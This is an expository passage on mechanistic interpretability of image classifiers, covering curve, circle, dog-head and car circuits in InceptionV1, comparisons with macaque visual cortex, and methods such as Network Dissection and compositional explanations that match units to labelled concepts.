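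Unlike convolutional networks, vision transformers cut the image into square patches, process each one as a separate item and exchange information between them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) repeated the radial tuning test in one of these networks and found curve detectors in its second layer. Each responded consistently to one angle, and together they covered the full range of angles. These detectors were features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from the layer, not single neurons, and the paper describes individual neurons in vision transformers as more polysemantic than those in convolutional networks. The result supports the idea that different kinds of networks learn to represent curves, but not that they all dedicate a neuron to each curve.

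The design of the network also affects what its detectors respond to. In the first layer of the same transformer, a feature for L-shaped corners fires only if the corner lies well within one patch. It does not respond when the border between patches splits the corner, even though both lines are still in the image. In a convolutional network, each unit reads overlapping patches, so at least one of them usually contains the whole shape.

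### Curve cells in the macaque brain

Macaques also have cells that respond to curves, mainly in a region of the visual cortex called V4. V4 receives signals by way of V1, where cells respond to edges and lines, and V2, where some cells respond to combinations of lines. *Transformation of shape information in the ventral pathway* (Connor, Brincat and Pasupathy, 2007) describes V4 cells that are selective for both the orientation and the curvature of a piece of boundary. For example, a cell may respond best to a boundary that bulges to the right. It distinguishes bulges from dents, much as the units in mixed3b distinguish a curve from its opposite.

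V4 cells also resemble the curve neurons in which changes to a shape they tolerate. Pasupathy, El-Shamayleh and Popovkina (2018), in *Visual Shape and Object Perception*, report that V4 cells keep their preferences when a shape moves within the receptive field, and that about 70% of the shape-selective ones do so when it changes size. Rotating the shape does change the response, as it does in InceptionV1. When researchers optimized images for a V4 cell, one of the most effective was a circular shape with lines sticking out of it, a faint parallel to combing.

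V4 cells differ in that their responses also depend on where the curve lies on the object. Connor and colleagues give the example of a cell that responds to a bulge at the lower right of a shape, as in the letter b, but not at the upper right, as in p. A unit in mixed3b applies the same weights everywhere in the image, so its response can depend on the curve's position on the object only to the extent that other parts of the object fall within its patch. *Structuring Sparsity* predicts that deeper layers of the network will combine curvature with position on the object, as V4 does.

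Most V4 cells represent single pieces of contour. Cells at the next stage, the posterior inferotemporal cortex, typically integrate two to four pieces. Brincat and Connor (2006), in *Dynamic shape synthesis in posterior inferotemporal cortex*, tracked how the responses of these cells develop after a shape appears. One cell was sensitive to two dents that face each other across a narrow neck. About 100 milliseconds after the shape appeared, it responded to shapes with either dent or both. By 200 milliseconds, it responded only to shapes with both.

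Connor and colleagues describe the cell's early response as a sum, which is a graded template, and its late response as a product, which is a strict conjunction. Averaging the cell's activity over the whole interval would have given a result between the two.

Not every cell changes so completely. Responses in this region range from mostly additive to mostly multiplicative, and across the population the selectivity for combinations builds up over about 60 milliseconds. Brincat and Connor show that a network whose cells repeatedly compare signals with one another can explain the delay. InceptionV1 has no such loops and passes each image through its layers once, so a unit in mixed3b cannot sharpen its response over time. Its responses to angles look more like the early phase of the macaque cells, when one fitting part is enough to produce some activity. Any counterpart to the late phase would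 have to be in deeper layers.

The objection about corners also applies to the macaque cells. Two parts that occur together create a join, and a cell that responds only to the pair might be selective for the shape of that join. The example cell could be selective for the narrow neck, which exists only when both dents are present.

More recent recordings show a similar delay within V4. Su and El-Shamayleh (2026), in *Optotagging in primate cortex uncovers excitatory and inhibitory neuron specializations*, made either excitatory or inhibitory cells sensitive to blue light so that they could tell which type they were recording. Cells became selective for the orientation of a bar after a median of 60 milliseconds and for the shape of a contour after a median of 110, though the second figure comes from only 12 cells. Of the excitatory cells that responded to images, 37% were selective for contour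 shape by a strict criterion, compared with 6% of the inhibitory ones. That 6% was a single cell, which the method may have misidentified as inhibitory.

More than half of the inhibitory cells did not respond to images. Su and El-Shamayleh suspected that these cells need several inputs at once, and tested two of the cells by adding weak blue light. The image and the light together evoked far more activity than the sum of what each evoked alone. A threshold could produce this effect if the image alone is too weak to exceed it.

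## How curves, circles, heads and cars are assembled in the weights

Recording from a curve unit shows which images make it fire, but researchers have to read the weights to learn how the network computes the response. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) points out that neuroscientists who map a brain's wiring learn only which cells connect, whereas anyone with a copy of an artificial network also has the sign and size of every connection. Even so, few people had examined weights beyond the first layer. First-layer weights apply directly to pixels, so researchers can display them as small images. A weight in a later layer connects two units, so it is hard to interpret until researchers know what both units detect.

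### Reading a grid of weights

The weights between two convolutional layers form an array indexed by the earlier unit, the later unit, and the horizontal and vertical offset between them. For each pair of earlier and later units, the weights form a small grid, often five by five. When the earlier unit fires at a given position in the grid, it excites the later unit if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

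Voss and colleagues label each unit with its optimized image, which they compare to naming variables while reverse-engineering a program. A mistake about what a unit detects therefore carries over to every grid that involves the unit.

The number of weights is also a problem. Layer mixed3a has 256 units, so a mixed3b unit that reads a five-by-five patch has 25 × 256 = 6,400 weights once the compression step and the convolution are multiplied together. Researchers usually examine only the grids with the largest weights.

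### From edges to lines

Many units in conv2d0 are Gabor filters, whose weights form parallel light and dark stripes. Each responds to an edge at a particular angle and position, and most have a partner with the opposite weights. If d is the difference in brightness across an edge, one filter outputs ReLU(d) and its partner outputs ReLU(−d). A unit in conv2d1 that adds the two outputs computes |d|, so it responds to the edge whichever side is darker. This union of two cases resembles the complex cell in Hubel and Wiesel's scheme. Each conv2d1 unit has a single weight for each conv2d0 unit, rather than a grid of weights, so it can combine features only at the same position.

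Conv2d2 has three-by-three grids of weights, so it can combine edges at different positions. About a quarter of its units detect lines by adding up edges of the same orientation at neighbouring positions. Others detect tiny curves, where the orientation of the edges changes from one position to the next, and one detects very small circles. These units are graded templates rather than strict conjunctions, because they still fire moderately for incomplete versions of their shapes.

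Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) also show, in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, that a boundary between two colours excites a line unit when the boundary runs along the line and inhibits the unit when the boundary runs across it. This holds for all hues, so the unit computes a union over colours while staying selective for orientation.

### Curves from tangents

Curve units in mixed3b take their input mainly from line units and simpler curve units one layer earlier. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues examined the grid of weights from a simpler curve unit to a full one of the same orientation. The large positive weights form an arc in the shape of the curve that the later unit detects, and the surrounding weights are small and negative or close to zero. The later unit therefore adds up short curves that lie along the arc and follow its direction at each point.

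A curve's direction changes along its length. On an arch, the left end rises and the right end falls, so an early curve unit tilted slightly towards the rising direction fits the left end better than the right. Its weights are often larger on the left side of the arch.

Early units for the opposite curve have negative weights all along the arc. Suppose the later unit reads five positions, with a weight of +1 for matching early curves and −1 for opposite ones. Let each early unit output 1 for its own curve and 0.4 for either the opposite curve or a straight line:

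| Stimulus | Matching early units | Opposite early units | Sum without inhibition | Sum with inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching curve | 1 | 0.4 | 5 | 3 |
| Opposite curve | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| Straight line | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | 0 |

A bias of −2 without inhibition would also silence the unit for the last two stimuli. But a stronger image would overcome the bias, whereas inhibition grows with the strength of the image. This is a likely reason the curve units in mixed3a respond weakly to the opposite curve and those in mixed3b do not respond to it.

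The excitatory part of this circuit most closely resembles an "at least k of n" condition. Losing one piece of the arc lowers the unit's total input but doesn't necessarily stop it from firing, as the responses to drawn angles also suggested. The inhibitory part adds a negation, since the unit needs both evidence for its own curve and the absence of evidence for the opposite one.

A vision transformer builds curves in a similar way. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, line features combine into a curve feature, which combines with other line and curve features into a detector for the upper halves of curves. The similarity is notable because a transformer uses no convolutions after its first step, though the features again come from a sparse autoencoder.

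### Circles, and curves that face outwards

A circle unit takes input from curve units of many orientations and gives each orientation positive weights on a different side of the centre. Arches above the centre excite it, as do bowl-shaped curves below. This placement makes the unit respond to a circle. If all the orientations had their positive weights at the same position, the unit would compute a union and fire for any curve there.

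If the placement is reversed, with bowls above the centre and arches below, the unit responds to curves that face away from the centre, a pattern Olah and colleagues call an evolute. The network builds circles and evolutes at several sizes. Small curves in conv2d2 form small circles in mixed3a, mid-sized curves in mixed3a form evolutes in mixed3b, and larger curves in mixed3b form large circles and evolutes in mixed4a.

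Whether a circle unit fires only for a whole circle depends on its bias, which a picture of the weight grids does not show. The same grids could belong to a strict conjunction or to a unit that also fires for half a circle.

*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) analyzes a circle unit more quantitatively. The method removes the weights that matter least to a unit's responses on a chosen set of images and keeps the rest as a subcircuit. The circle unit's responses to arcs at different rotations depended on separable sets of weights, while its responses to arcs of different sizes at the same rotation depended on the same set. This fits a unit that adds up arcs from separate inputs, and shows how one detector can tolerate changes in size.

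As a control, the study split a set of images of terriers and metal cylinders at random into two halves. The subcircuits for the two halves overlapped closely, so the method does not produce separate subcircuits for just any two sets of images. However, it does not show how many arcs the circle unit needs, because separate inputs can feed a conjunction, a union or a graded template.

### Detecting the absence of colour

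One unit in mixed3a responds to black-and-white regions. Almost all of its large weights are negative and come from units that detect colours, so it approximates NOT (red OR blue OR green OR …). This is equivalent to the conjunction (NOT red) AND (NOT blue) AND (NOT green) AND ….

Negative weights can only lower a unit's total, so something else, such as a positive bias, must raise it above zero. The simplest such unit is ReLU(1 − c₁ − c₂ − …), where each c is the output of a colour unit. It is the many-colour version of ReLU(1 − A − B), the unit that fires only when both parts are missing.

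Some later units respond when one side of their patch is black and white and the other side is coloured, and they occur in several orientations. Units that combine these orientations around a centre respond to a black-and-white middle with a coloured surround. Voss and colleagues trace one such unit, mixed3b:208, back two layers to conv2d2. Multiplying the weights of the two layers shows that the unit's inputs together respond to a lack of colour in the middle.

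### The same weights, rotated

Each unit in a family of curve detectors has nearly the same weights as the others, turned to a different angle. Researchers call this pattern equivariance and write it as f(g·x) = g·f(x), where x is the image, g is a rotation and f gives the outputs of the whole family. If ten curve units are evenly spaced around a full circle, turning the image by 36° moves each output to the next unit.

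Equivariance means that, up to rotation, the weights between two units depend only on their relative angle. Two layers with ten curve units each have 100 grids of weights between them, but under perfect symmetry only ten are distinct and the other 90 are rotated copies. Rohin Shah, summarizing this work in the Alignment Newsletter, estimates that symmetry reduces how much there is to understand in the curve circuit by a factor of about fifty.

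The rotational symmetry of the curve units is approximate. A square grid maps onto itself under a quarter turn but not under a turn of 36°, and the curve family has gaps between its orientations. Olah and colleagues illustrate the weights with four curve units, chosen for their clean weights and their even spacing of exactly 90°. At those four orientations, early units excite later units of the same orientation along the tangent and inhibit later units of the opposite orientation.

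To test whether people were only reading these families into the network, Olah and colleagues trained a new one in which they forced half the units to have 16 rotated copies. They had not tuned this network, so its accuracy was very poor, but its version of mixed3b contained curve detectors, boundary detectors and detectors for parting fur, like those in InceptionV1. They count this as a successful prediction, but it is a fairly loose one because they judged the resemblance from optimized images.

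*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation for such symmetry. If a whole network responds symmetrically to some change in its input, then some set of weights computes the same function and makes every layer symmetric too. The proof assumes that the weights are identifiable, meaning roughly that the function determines them apart from trivial changes such as reordering the units.

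The theorem applies only loosely to rotated curves in a photo classifier, because most photographs are upright and the network doesn't have to treat an upside-down dog like an upright one. It fits mirror images better, because a mirrored photograph of a dog still looks ordinary. Consistent with this, rotated families become less prominent in InceptionV1's middle layers and mirrored pairs become common.

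### Dog heads facing left and right

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues followed one mirrored pair of pathways, for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, through three layers. At each stage, units in the two pathways inhibit each other.

Position matters in both pathways, although the network could have detected dog heads more simply by adding up eyes, fur and snouts wherever they occur. For example, units for a head with a neck are excited by a head only on the side where it would be if the animal faced the unit's preferred direction. This step resembles a conjunction of a head and a neck in a particular arrangement, but the grids do not show that both are necessary.

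The final step is a union, and its weights also depend on position. Left-facing and right-facing heads excite the later unit in regions that extend from the centre in opposite directions, so the snout ends up in about the same place in both cases. Such a union can respond to either view without confusing different parts of the head.

Inhibition between the pathways changes what the union computes. Let L and R be the evidence for the two directions, each 0 or 1. The left pathway outputs ReLU(L − wR), the right one outputs ReLU(R − wL), and the later unit adds them:

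| Inhibition w | Left or right alone | Both | Closest operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | Sum of the two |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Pure union |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | XOR |

Olah and colleagues describe the circuit as having some properties of XOR. The difference from OR matters little in ordinary photographs, because two dogs rarely face opposite ways in the same part of an image. The inhibition is more useful when one head provides some evidence for both directions, since it suppresses the direction with weaker evidence.

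Some more direct connections from parts of heads to the later units bypass the two pathways, so we cannot tell from the mirrored weights alone how much the network depends on those pathways. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, adds that removing the right-facing head-and-neck detector causes the network to misclassify animals that face right, so that pathway has at least some effect on the final answer.

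Another mirrored pair of units detects a person beside an animal. In one unit, human detectors excite the unit from one side of the patch and inhibit it from the other, while dog detectors and some other units do the reverse. The second unit has the two sides swapped. Each grid of weights thus treats an object as evidence for the combination when it is in the right place and as evidence against it when it is in the wrong place.

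### Windows above wheels

A unit in mixed4c detects cars in the same way. Its three strongest inputs from the previous layer respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. Window detectors excite it near the top of its patch, and wheel detectors near the bottom.

Voss and colleagues also displayed this arrangement by optimizing one image for each position in the grid, using all the input weights at that position together. The resulting images show windows above wheels. These images give a quick overview, but they can mislead when one position responds to several unrelated things, because a single image has to represent all of them.

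The arrangement does not show that the car unit needs both windows and wheels. Take an invented unit with weights of +1 for windows along the top and −0.5 along the bottom, the reverse for wheels, and a bias of −1:

| Image | Pre-activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| One window above one wheel | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| One wheel above one window | −0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = −2 | 0 |
| One window at the top | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
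| One wheel at the bottom | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Two windows at the top | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 |

The unit passes the four-condition test for one window and one wheel, and rejects the pair when they are in the wrong order, but a row of windows on a building could excite it as much as a car does. Input from a car body detector, or inhibition from a building detector, might help it distinguish the two. Based on the window and wheel grids alone, the safest description of the trained unit is a spatial template for cars. Calling it a conjunction requires evidence of how it responds to incomplete cars.

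The next layer spreads this car feature over several units that seem mainly to detect dogs, instead of giving it another dedicated unit. Olah and colleagues regard this as evidence that superposition is useful to the network and not just a failure to separate cars from dogs, because the two were already separate one layer earlier.

Each receiving unit now fires for either a dog or a car. A later unit can still detect cars by combining the outputs of several of these units, provided that cars and dogs rarely appear together.

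### A curve detector written by hand

A correct account of curve detection should be enough to build a curve detector. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built one in *Curve Circuits* by setting the weights of an artificial network by hand. According to Olah, they used a short Python program to fill in the weights of hundreds of units across five layers.

The program followed the chain from Gabor filters to lines and early curves, and then to full curves. At each step it placed positive weights along the tangent of the target shape and repeated the pattern at different orientations. Shah reports that one of the researchers set the values without looking at the original network's weights, and that the result has around 50,000 parameters. A short program can produce so many because most are rotated copies of a few patterns.

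Cammarata and colleagues compared the artificial units with the trained ones on drawn curves and found similar responses across a range of radii and orientations. This shows that the proposed algorithm is *sufficient* to detect such curves. The comparison also guards against accepting a description of the weights that sounds convincing but leaves out something essential to the detector.

The artificial network does not show that InceptionV1 uses only this algorithm. Two programs can give the same answers on one set of inputs by different methods, and the artificial network was designed for drawn curves. Shah notes that it is less robust than InceptionV1 to colours and textures, so the trained weights must also do something that the artificial network leaves out. The design was also not independent of InceptionV1, since the researchers had learned the algorithm by studying it.

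Photographs would provide a stricter test. One could compare the handwritten and trained units on the many patches that excite the trained units weakly, where the labels left much of the output unexplained. One could also replace the trained units with the handwritten ones and measure how much the classifier's accuracy falls. Agreement on drawn curves supports the main explanation of the large weights, but is much weaker evidence about the rest of the 6,400 inputs to each unit.

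### What the weight diagrams leave out

Small weights can matter when there are many of them. Suppose 100 of a unit's 6,400 weights have magnitude 0.5, the other 6,300 have magnitude 0.02, and 10% of the inputs are active with a strength of 1. About 630 small weights then contribute. If their signs are random, their total is typically around 0.5 in magnitude, the same as one large weight. If the small weights active for some kind of image all have the same sign, their total magnitude is 12.6, about the same as 25 large weights.

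Olah and colleagues do not understand the role of the curve units' many smaller weights. Voss and colleagues do not know how much of the explanation lies in those weights, but suspect they may be important because some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several different features. When a unit that responds to five features connects to another that responds to five, a single weight represents 25 possible connections between features. Some may be useful, while others are side effects of features sharing the same units.

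Researchers call weights of the latter kind interference weights. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider them a central obstacle to explaining how a network behaves in general, rather than on one example. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes the same difficulty in language, where a polysemantic neuron contributes to different features in different contexts but has the same weights in all of them. The clean curve circuits may therefore be easier to interpret than most of the network.

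Multiplying weights across a ReLU can also hide a connection completely. Voss and colleagues give the example of mixed3b:345, which detects boundaries between objects. One cue for a boundary is a change from fine detail to a smooth area, such as a blurred background, and separate units in mixed3a detect the change in each direction.

Let F₁ and F₂ be the amounts of fine detail on the two sides. The boundary unit adds the two direction-specific units:

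ReLU(F₁ − F₂) + ReLU(F₂ − F₁) = |F₁ − F₂|

Without the ReLUs, the sum is (F₁ − F₂) + (F₂ − F₁) = 0. Multiplying the weights therefore makes fine detail appear to have no effect, even though a difference in detail strongly excites the boundary unit. The Gabor pairs and the opposing dog heads have the same form, so this shortcut is particularly unreliable for a union of opposite cases. For the compression step inside a single layer, it may work well in some circuits and badly in others.

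One remedy is to calculate how a small change in an earlier unit would affect the later one for a particular image, with each ReLU on or off as it is for that image. Another is to find the largest such effect that any image can produce. Both recover information that is lost when the weights are multiplied, but neither gives a single grid that holds for every image.

The published examples are also a selected sample. Olah and colleagues chose the curve units and hue-detecting units in their symmetry diagrams because those units have simple weights. In 2020, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, with much better coverage in the early layers. These circuits show that a trained network can contain readable combinations, but most of its combinations may be harder to read.

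### Finding circuits automatically

Later researchers have tried to find circuits without inspecting every unit by hand. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* scored the connections in AlexNet by how much they contributed to each of its 1,000 category outputs, then removed the lowest-scoring ones. It measured how well each remaining circuit could substitute for the original output. A median of 5.0% of the connections was enough to keep 85% of the unpruned score on this measure.

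This gives some support for concentrating on a small part of the network. But the remaining 5% may still be too large to read, and a circuit can preserve most of an output without being made of steps a person could name. The missing 15% could also include the unusual images for which small weights matter most.

In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) aimed to find circuits that each correspond to one visual concept. Given an image, their program builds each circuit by checking whether one neuron depends on another and whether the two respond to related concepts. From one image, it found 20 circuits in ResNet50, a convolutional classifier. Checking for related concepts makes the circuits easier to interpret, but it may also exclude real connections between features that seem unrelated, such as the car unit and the dog detectors.

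Methods developed for language models work at a coarser scale. They treat a transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and blocks of ordinary neurons, and look for the smallest set of connections that accounts for a behaviour. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) applies this approach to vision transformers. It had been unclear whether the approach was feasible there. A circuit between whole blocks can show which parts of the network matter, but may not show whether a neuron in a block responds only when a wheel and a window are both present.

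Another option is to train a network whose weights are easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trained language models in which the vast majority of weights were exactly zero. Their circuits for particular tasks were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models at the same loss, and many neurons corresponded to simple concepts. Training this way avoids most of the small weights that make InceptionV1 harder to read. However, for a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the models easier to interpret but worse at predicting text.

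## Matching units to labelled parts and objects

For InceptionV1, people worked out what each unit detects by looking at optimized images and photographs. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the naming of units. Its program runs a network on photographs in which people have outlined wheels, windows, dogs and many other things. It then names each unit after the kind of thing whose outlines best match the places where the unit fires strongly.

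### Scoring the overlap

The photographs come from Broden, a collection that merges several datasets and has 1,197 labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg is labelled cat, leg and black.

For each unit, the program finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the collection. It enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of the photograph and marks every pixel above that level. For each label, it divides the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled by the number that are marked, labelled or both. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU).

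Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, wheels cover 2,000, and 500 pixels belong to both groups. Together the groups cover 1,000 + 2,000 − 500 = 2,500 pixels, so the score is 500/2,500 = 0.20. Half of the pixels the unit marks fall outside the wheels, and it leaves three quarters of the wheel pixels unmarked. Both errors lower the score.

Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector of its best-matching label if the score is above 0.04. This threshold is low, because when the unit and the label cover equal areas, only about 8% of the unit's pixels have to lie on the labelled thing. The threshold is still well above chance, since a unit that fired at random would score about 0.003 for a label covering 1% of all pixels.

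The fixed share of 0.5% also limits the score. If a label covers 5% of all pixels, a unit that marks 0.5% of them can score at most 0.10, even if it never marks a wrong pixel. If the label covers more than 12.5%, the unit cannot reach 0.04. These limits are approximate because the program leaves out images that have no label of the relevant category. Changing the 0.04 cutoff changes how many units count as detectors, but Bau and colleagues found that it did not change which networks had more detectors.

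With 1,197 labels, some will match a unit by luck. As a control, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them, which together held the same information. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct labels, so arbitrary directions in the layer would not produce the original matches. Mixtures can be scored in the same way as neurons, so *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit as anything that turns an input into a single number, including a feature from a sparse autoencoder.

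Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the labels, using only units that raters had already described consistently. In the last convolutional layer, people accepted 71% of the program's labels and 91% of the labels that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

### How many parts and objects

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the same work, sorted AlexNet's units by the kind of thing that people said they detect:

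| Convolutional layer | Units | With an agreed description | Parts | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 0 | 22 |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 13 | 109 |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 17 | 127 |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 16 | 114 |

Object detectors make up 2% of the units in the first layer and 45% in the last. Object descriptions are less reliable in early layers. A second group of raters accepted 68% of them in layer 2 and 90% in layer 5. Few units in any layer count as part detectors, but this may be an undercount, because a person who sees a unit fire for the lower half of many cars may just write "car".

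In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined VGG-16, a deeper network from a scene-recognition project. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part. Two layers earlier, the units matched 28 kinds of object and 25 kinds of part. The number of kinds of part therefore peaks slightly earlier than the number of kinds of object. This would happen if later units combined parts into objects, but the counts do not show that they do. These figures are not comparable with those for AlexNet, because they count distinct labels instead of units, and "part" here includes the top, bottom, left or right half of any object.

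ResNet matched the most distinct labels in its last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) and AlexNet. Networks trained to recognize scenes matched more labels than those trained on ImageNet, probably because a scene contains many objects. A network trained to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors. The best individual matches, for buses and airplanes in ResNet and DenseNet, scored above 0.25.

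Zhou and colleagues also tracked some units through training. One unit matched "road" before it matched "car", and another matched "road" before "airplane". Cars and airplanes often stand on tarmac, so a unit's label can change while the unit keeps firing for much the same photographs.

### When the nearest label is wrong

Unit 372 in InceptionV1's mixed3b matches "cat" better than any other label, but it appears to detect whiskers that point left. The researchers who sorted the network's early units into families by hand noticed this and many similar cases in the same layer. In those cases, units that appear to detect curves, boundaries or eyes weakly matched labels for whole objects, which such an early layer is unlikely to detect. If a dataset has no label for whiskers, "cat" may be the best available match, because whiskers seldom appear without a cat.

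Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score poorly if Broden has no label for what it detects. The whisker unit is a more awkward case because a missing label can also produce a plausible wrong answer. In AlexNet, the program labelled one unit "crosswalk", while people described it as "horizontal lines". Both descriptions fit photographs of crosswalks, and only images of other striped things could distinguish between them.

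One remedy is a longer list of labels. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) lets the user name any concepts, which a segmentation model then outlines in the images. A researcher who suspected that a unit responds to whiskers could add them to the list, but someone still has to think of each concept first.

Outlines made by a segmentation model also contain errors. The one that Bau and colleagues used in 2020 had an average IoU of only 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts when tested against human labels. If a unit's activation doesn't match the model's outline, the outline may be wrong. La Rosa and Gilpin therefore also examine how the explanations change when a model replaces human labellers.

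### Searching for formulas

A single label cannot describe a unit that fires for several things. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) searched for formulas that join labels with AND, OR and NOT, drawing on 1,105 labels. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognize scenes. Their search scores every label by IoU, keeps the ten best, extends each with another label, and again keeps the ten best.

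The average score rose from 0.059 for single labels to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten labels, an increase of 68%. Some increase was certain, because the search over long formulas includes all the short ones. Even at 0.099, the area where a unit and its formula overlap is less than a tenth of the total area they cover together.

Some formulas correct a misleading name. Unit 106 matches "bullring" with a score of 0.05. A three-label formula raises the score to 0.12, and a ten-label formula raises it to 0.17. The ten-label formula covers pitches, baseball fields and tennis, volleyball and badminton courts, but excludes football fields, so the unit seems to detect most kinds of sports ground.

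Mu and Andreas inspected the formulas of 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 69% described a meaningful combination, while 31% included at least some unrelated things. They sorted the 88 meaningful ones into three groups:

| Kind of formula | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Labels with related meanings | 50 | Kinds of tower |
| Labels that share only an appearance | 28 | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape (vertical rails) |
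| One thing but not another | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |

"Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" sounds like a union of three unrelated things, but all three have vertical rails, which the collection has no label for. Mu and Andreas found a clearer case of an unrelated union in a language network that judged whether one sentence follows from another. One of its units fired when the two sentences shared most of their words, or when the first contained "basket" or "tv".

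None of the three groups is a plain conjunction, partly because the method evaluates each formula one pixel at a time. "Wheel AND window" is true only where the same pixel belongs to both a wheel and a window. This almost never happens, so the formula scores about zero. "Wheel OR window" could score well for the car unit in InceptionV1, and the method would then describe the unit as a union even if it needed both parts. AND is useful only for labels that overlap, such as a colour and an object. Mu and Andreas left relations like ABOVE and BELOW to later work, and others have since added relative position.

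The search also favours unions over intersections. Suppose a unit marks exactly the 100 pixels where labels A and B overlap, and each label covers 2,000 pixels. "A AND B" would score 1, but A and B alone each score only 100/2,000 = 0.05. If ten other labels score higher, the program drops both and never tries the combination. If a unit instead marks exactly the union of two separate labels that cover 50 pixels each, either label alone scores 0.5 and is likely to be kept. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) removes this weakness with a search that discards a formula only after proving that no formula built from it could score highest.

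### Why a formula is not a mechanism

A better search finds the formula that fits best, but the fit depends on where the program sets the activation threshold. Take the graded unit ReLU(wheel + window) and 1,000 images with labels for the whole image. Of these, 100 show both parts, 50 only a wheel, 50 only a window and 800 neither:

| Activations that count | Images marked | Score for "wheel AND window" | Score for "wheel OR window" |
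|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Above 0 | 200 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The same unit perfectly fits a conjunction at the higher threshold and a union at the lower one. Network Dissection uses only the top 0.5% of activations, where a graded template is most likely to resemble a conjunction. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divide a unit's activations into several ranges and search for a formula for each. For the unit in the table, this would show that one part is enough for a weak response.

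Even formulas for all the ranges would only describe which images go with which activations. The formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" fits a unit that blue inhibits, but it fits equally well a unit that gets no input from blue and is excited by white foam and brown water. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to recolour the river in the same image or read the unit's weights.

### A direct test for object parts

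In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) started from the parts instead of the units. They took 105 labelled parts from 16 kinds of object, such as a bicycle's wheel or a cow's head, and tested how well units in a version of AlexNet trained for object detection could detect each one.

The test favoured the network in three ways. It used training images cropped to the object, which left little background to cause false alarms. A separate program learned to shift and resize the region each unit responds to so that it fitted the part. Another program searched for the best set of units for each part, because one unit may detect wheels seen from the side and another wheels seen at an angle.

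Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues measured average precision, which is 100 if a detector finds every example of a part before raising any false alarm. Averaged over the 105 parts, the best single unit scored 9.0 in the first layer and 19.0 in the fifth. The best team of units in the fifth layer scored 24.2. Without adjusting position and size, single units in the fifth layer scored only 6.1. Scores were much higher for large or distinctive parts than for small ones. A single unit scored 58 for a person's head and 57 for a bicycle wheel, but the best unit for a person's foot scored 1.6.

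Training also affected how well the teams of units did at detecting parts. They scored 26.1 in a VGG-16 trained to detect objects, but only 18.1 in an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. Scene training thus produces weaker part detectors, although it produces more object detectors by Zhou and colleagues' count.

The number of parts that the network "detects" depends on the criterion:

| Criterion, fifth layer of AlexNet | Parts that meet it, out of 105 |
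|---|---|
| A team of units has an average precision above 30 | 34 |
| A team finds more than half of the examples, ignoring false alarms | 71 |
| People recognize the part in a unit's strongest responses | 59 |

The second criterion is easier to meet than the first because a team of units can meet it while also responding to many other things. For the third, people saw only the ten images of each kind of object that activated a unit most strongly, and at least seven had to show the same thing. A unit could therefore pass and still fail to respond to most examples of the part. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suspect that this led earlier researchers to overestimate the number of part detectors.

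For a given kind of object, people found that about 7% of the units responded consistently to a part, 3% to the background and 10% to something else, such as a colour, a piece of a part or an assembly of several parts. A unit that responds to an assembly may be a conjunction detector, but it would be a poor detector of any one part. The study did not test whether such a unit stopped firing when one part of the assembly was removed. Another unit fired for wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats. It could detect any of several unrelated parts, or something they share, such as contact with the ground.

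### Do hidden layers contain object detectors?

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) began the debate over whole objects with *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, which reported that a network trained only to recognize scenes develops units that detect objects. They showed people the 60 images that excited a unit most strongly. If more than 75% of the images had the same thing in the region that excited the unit, they counted it as a detector.

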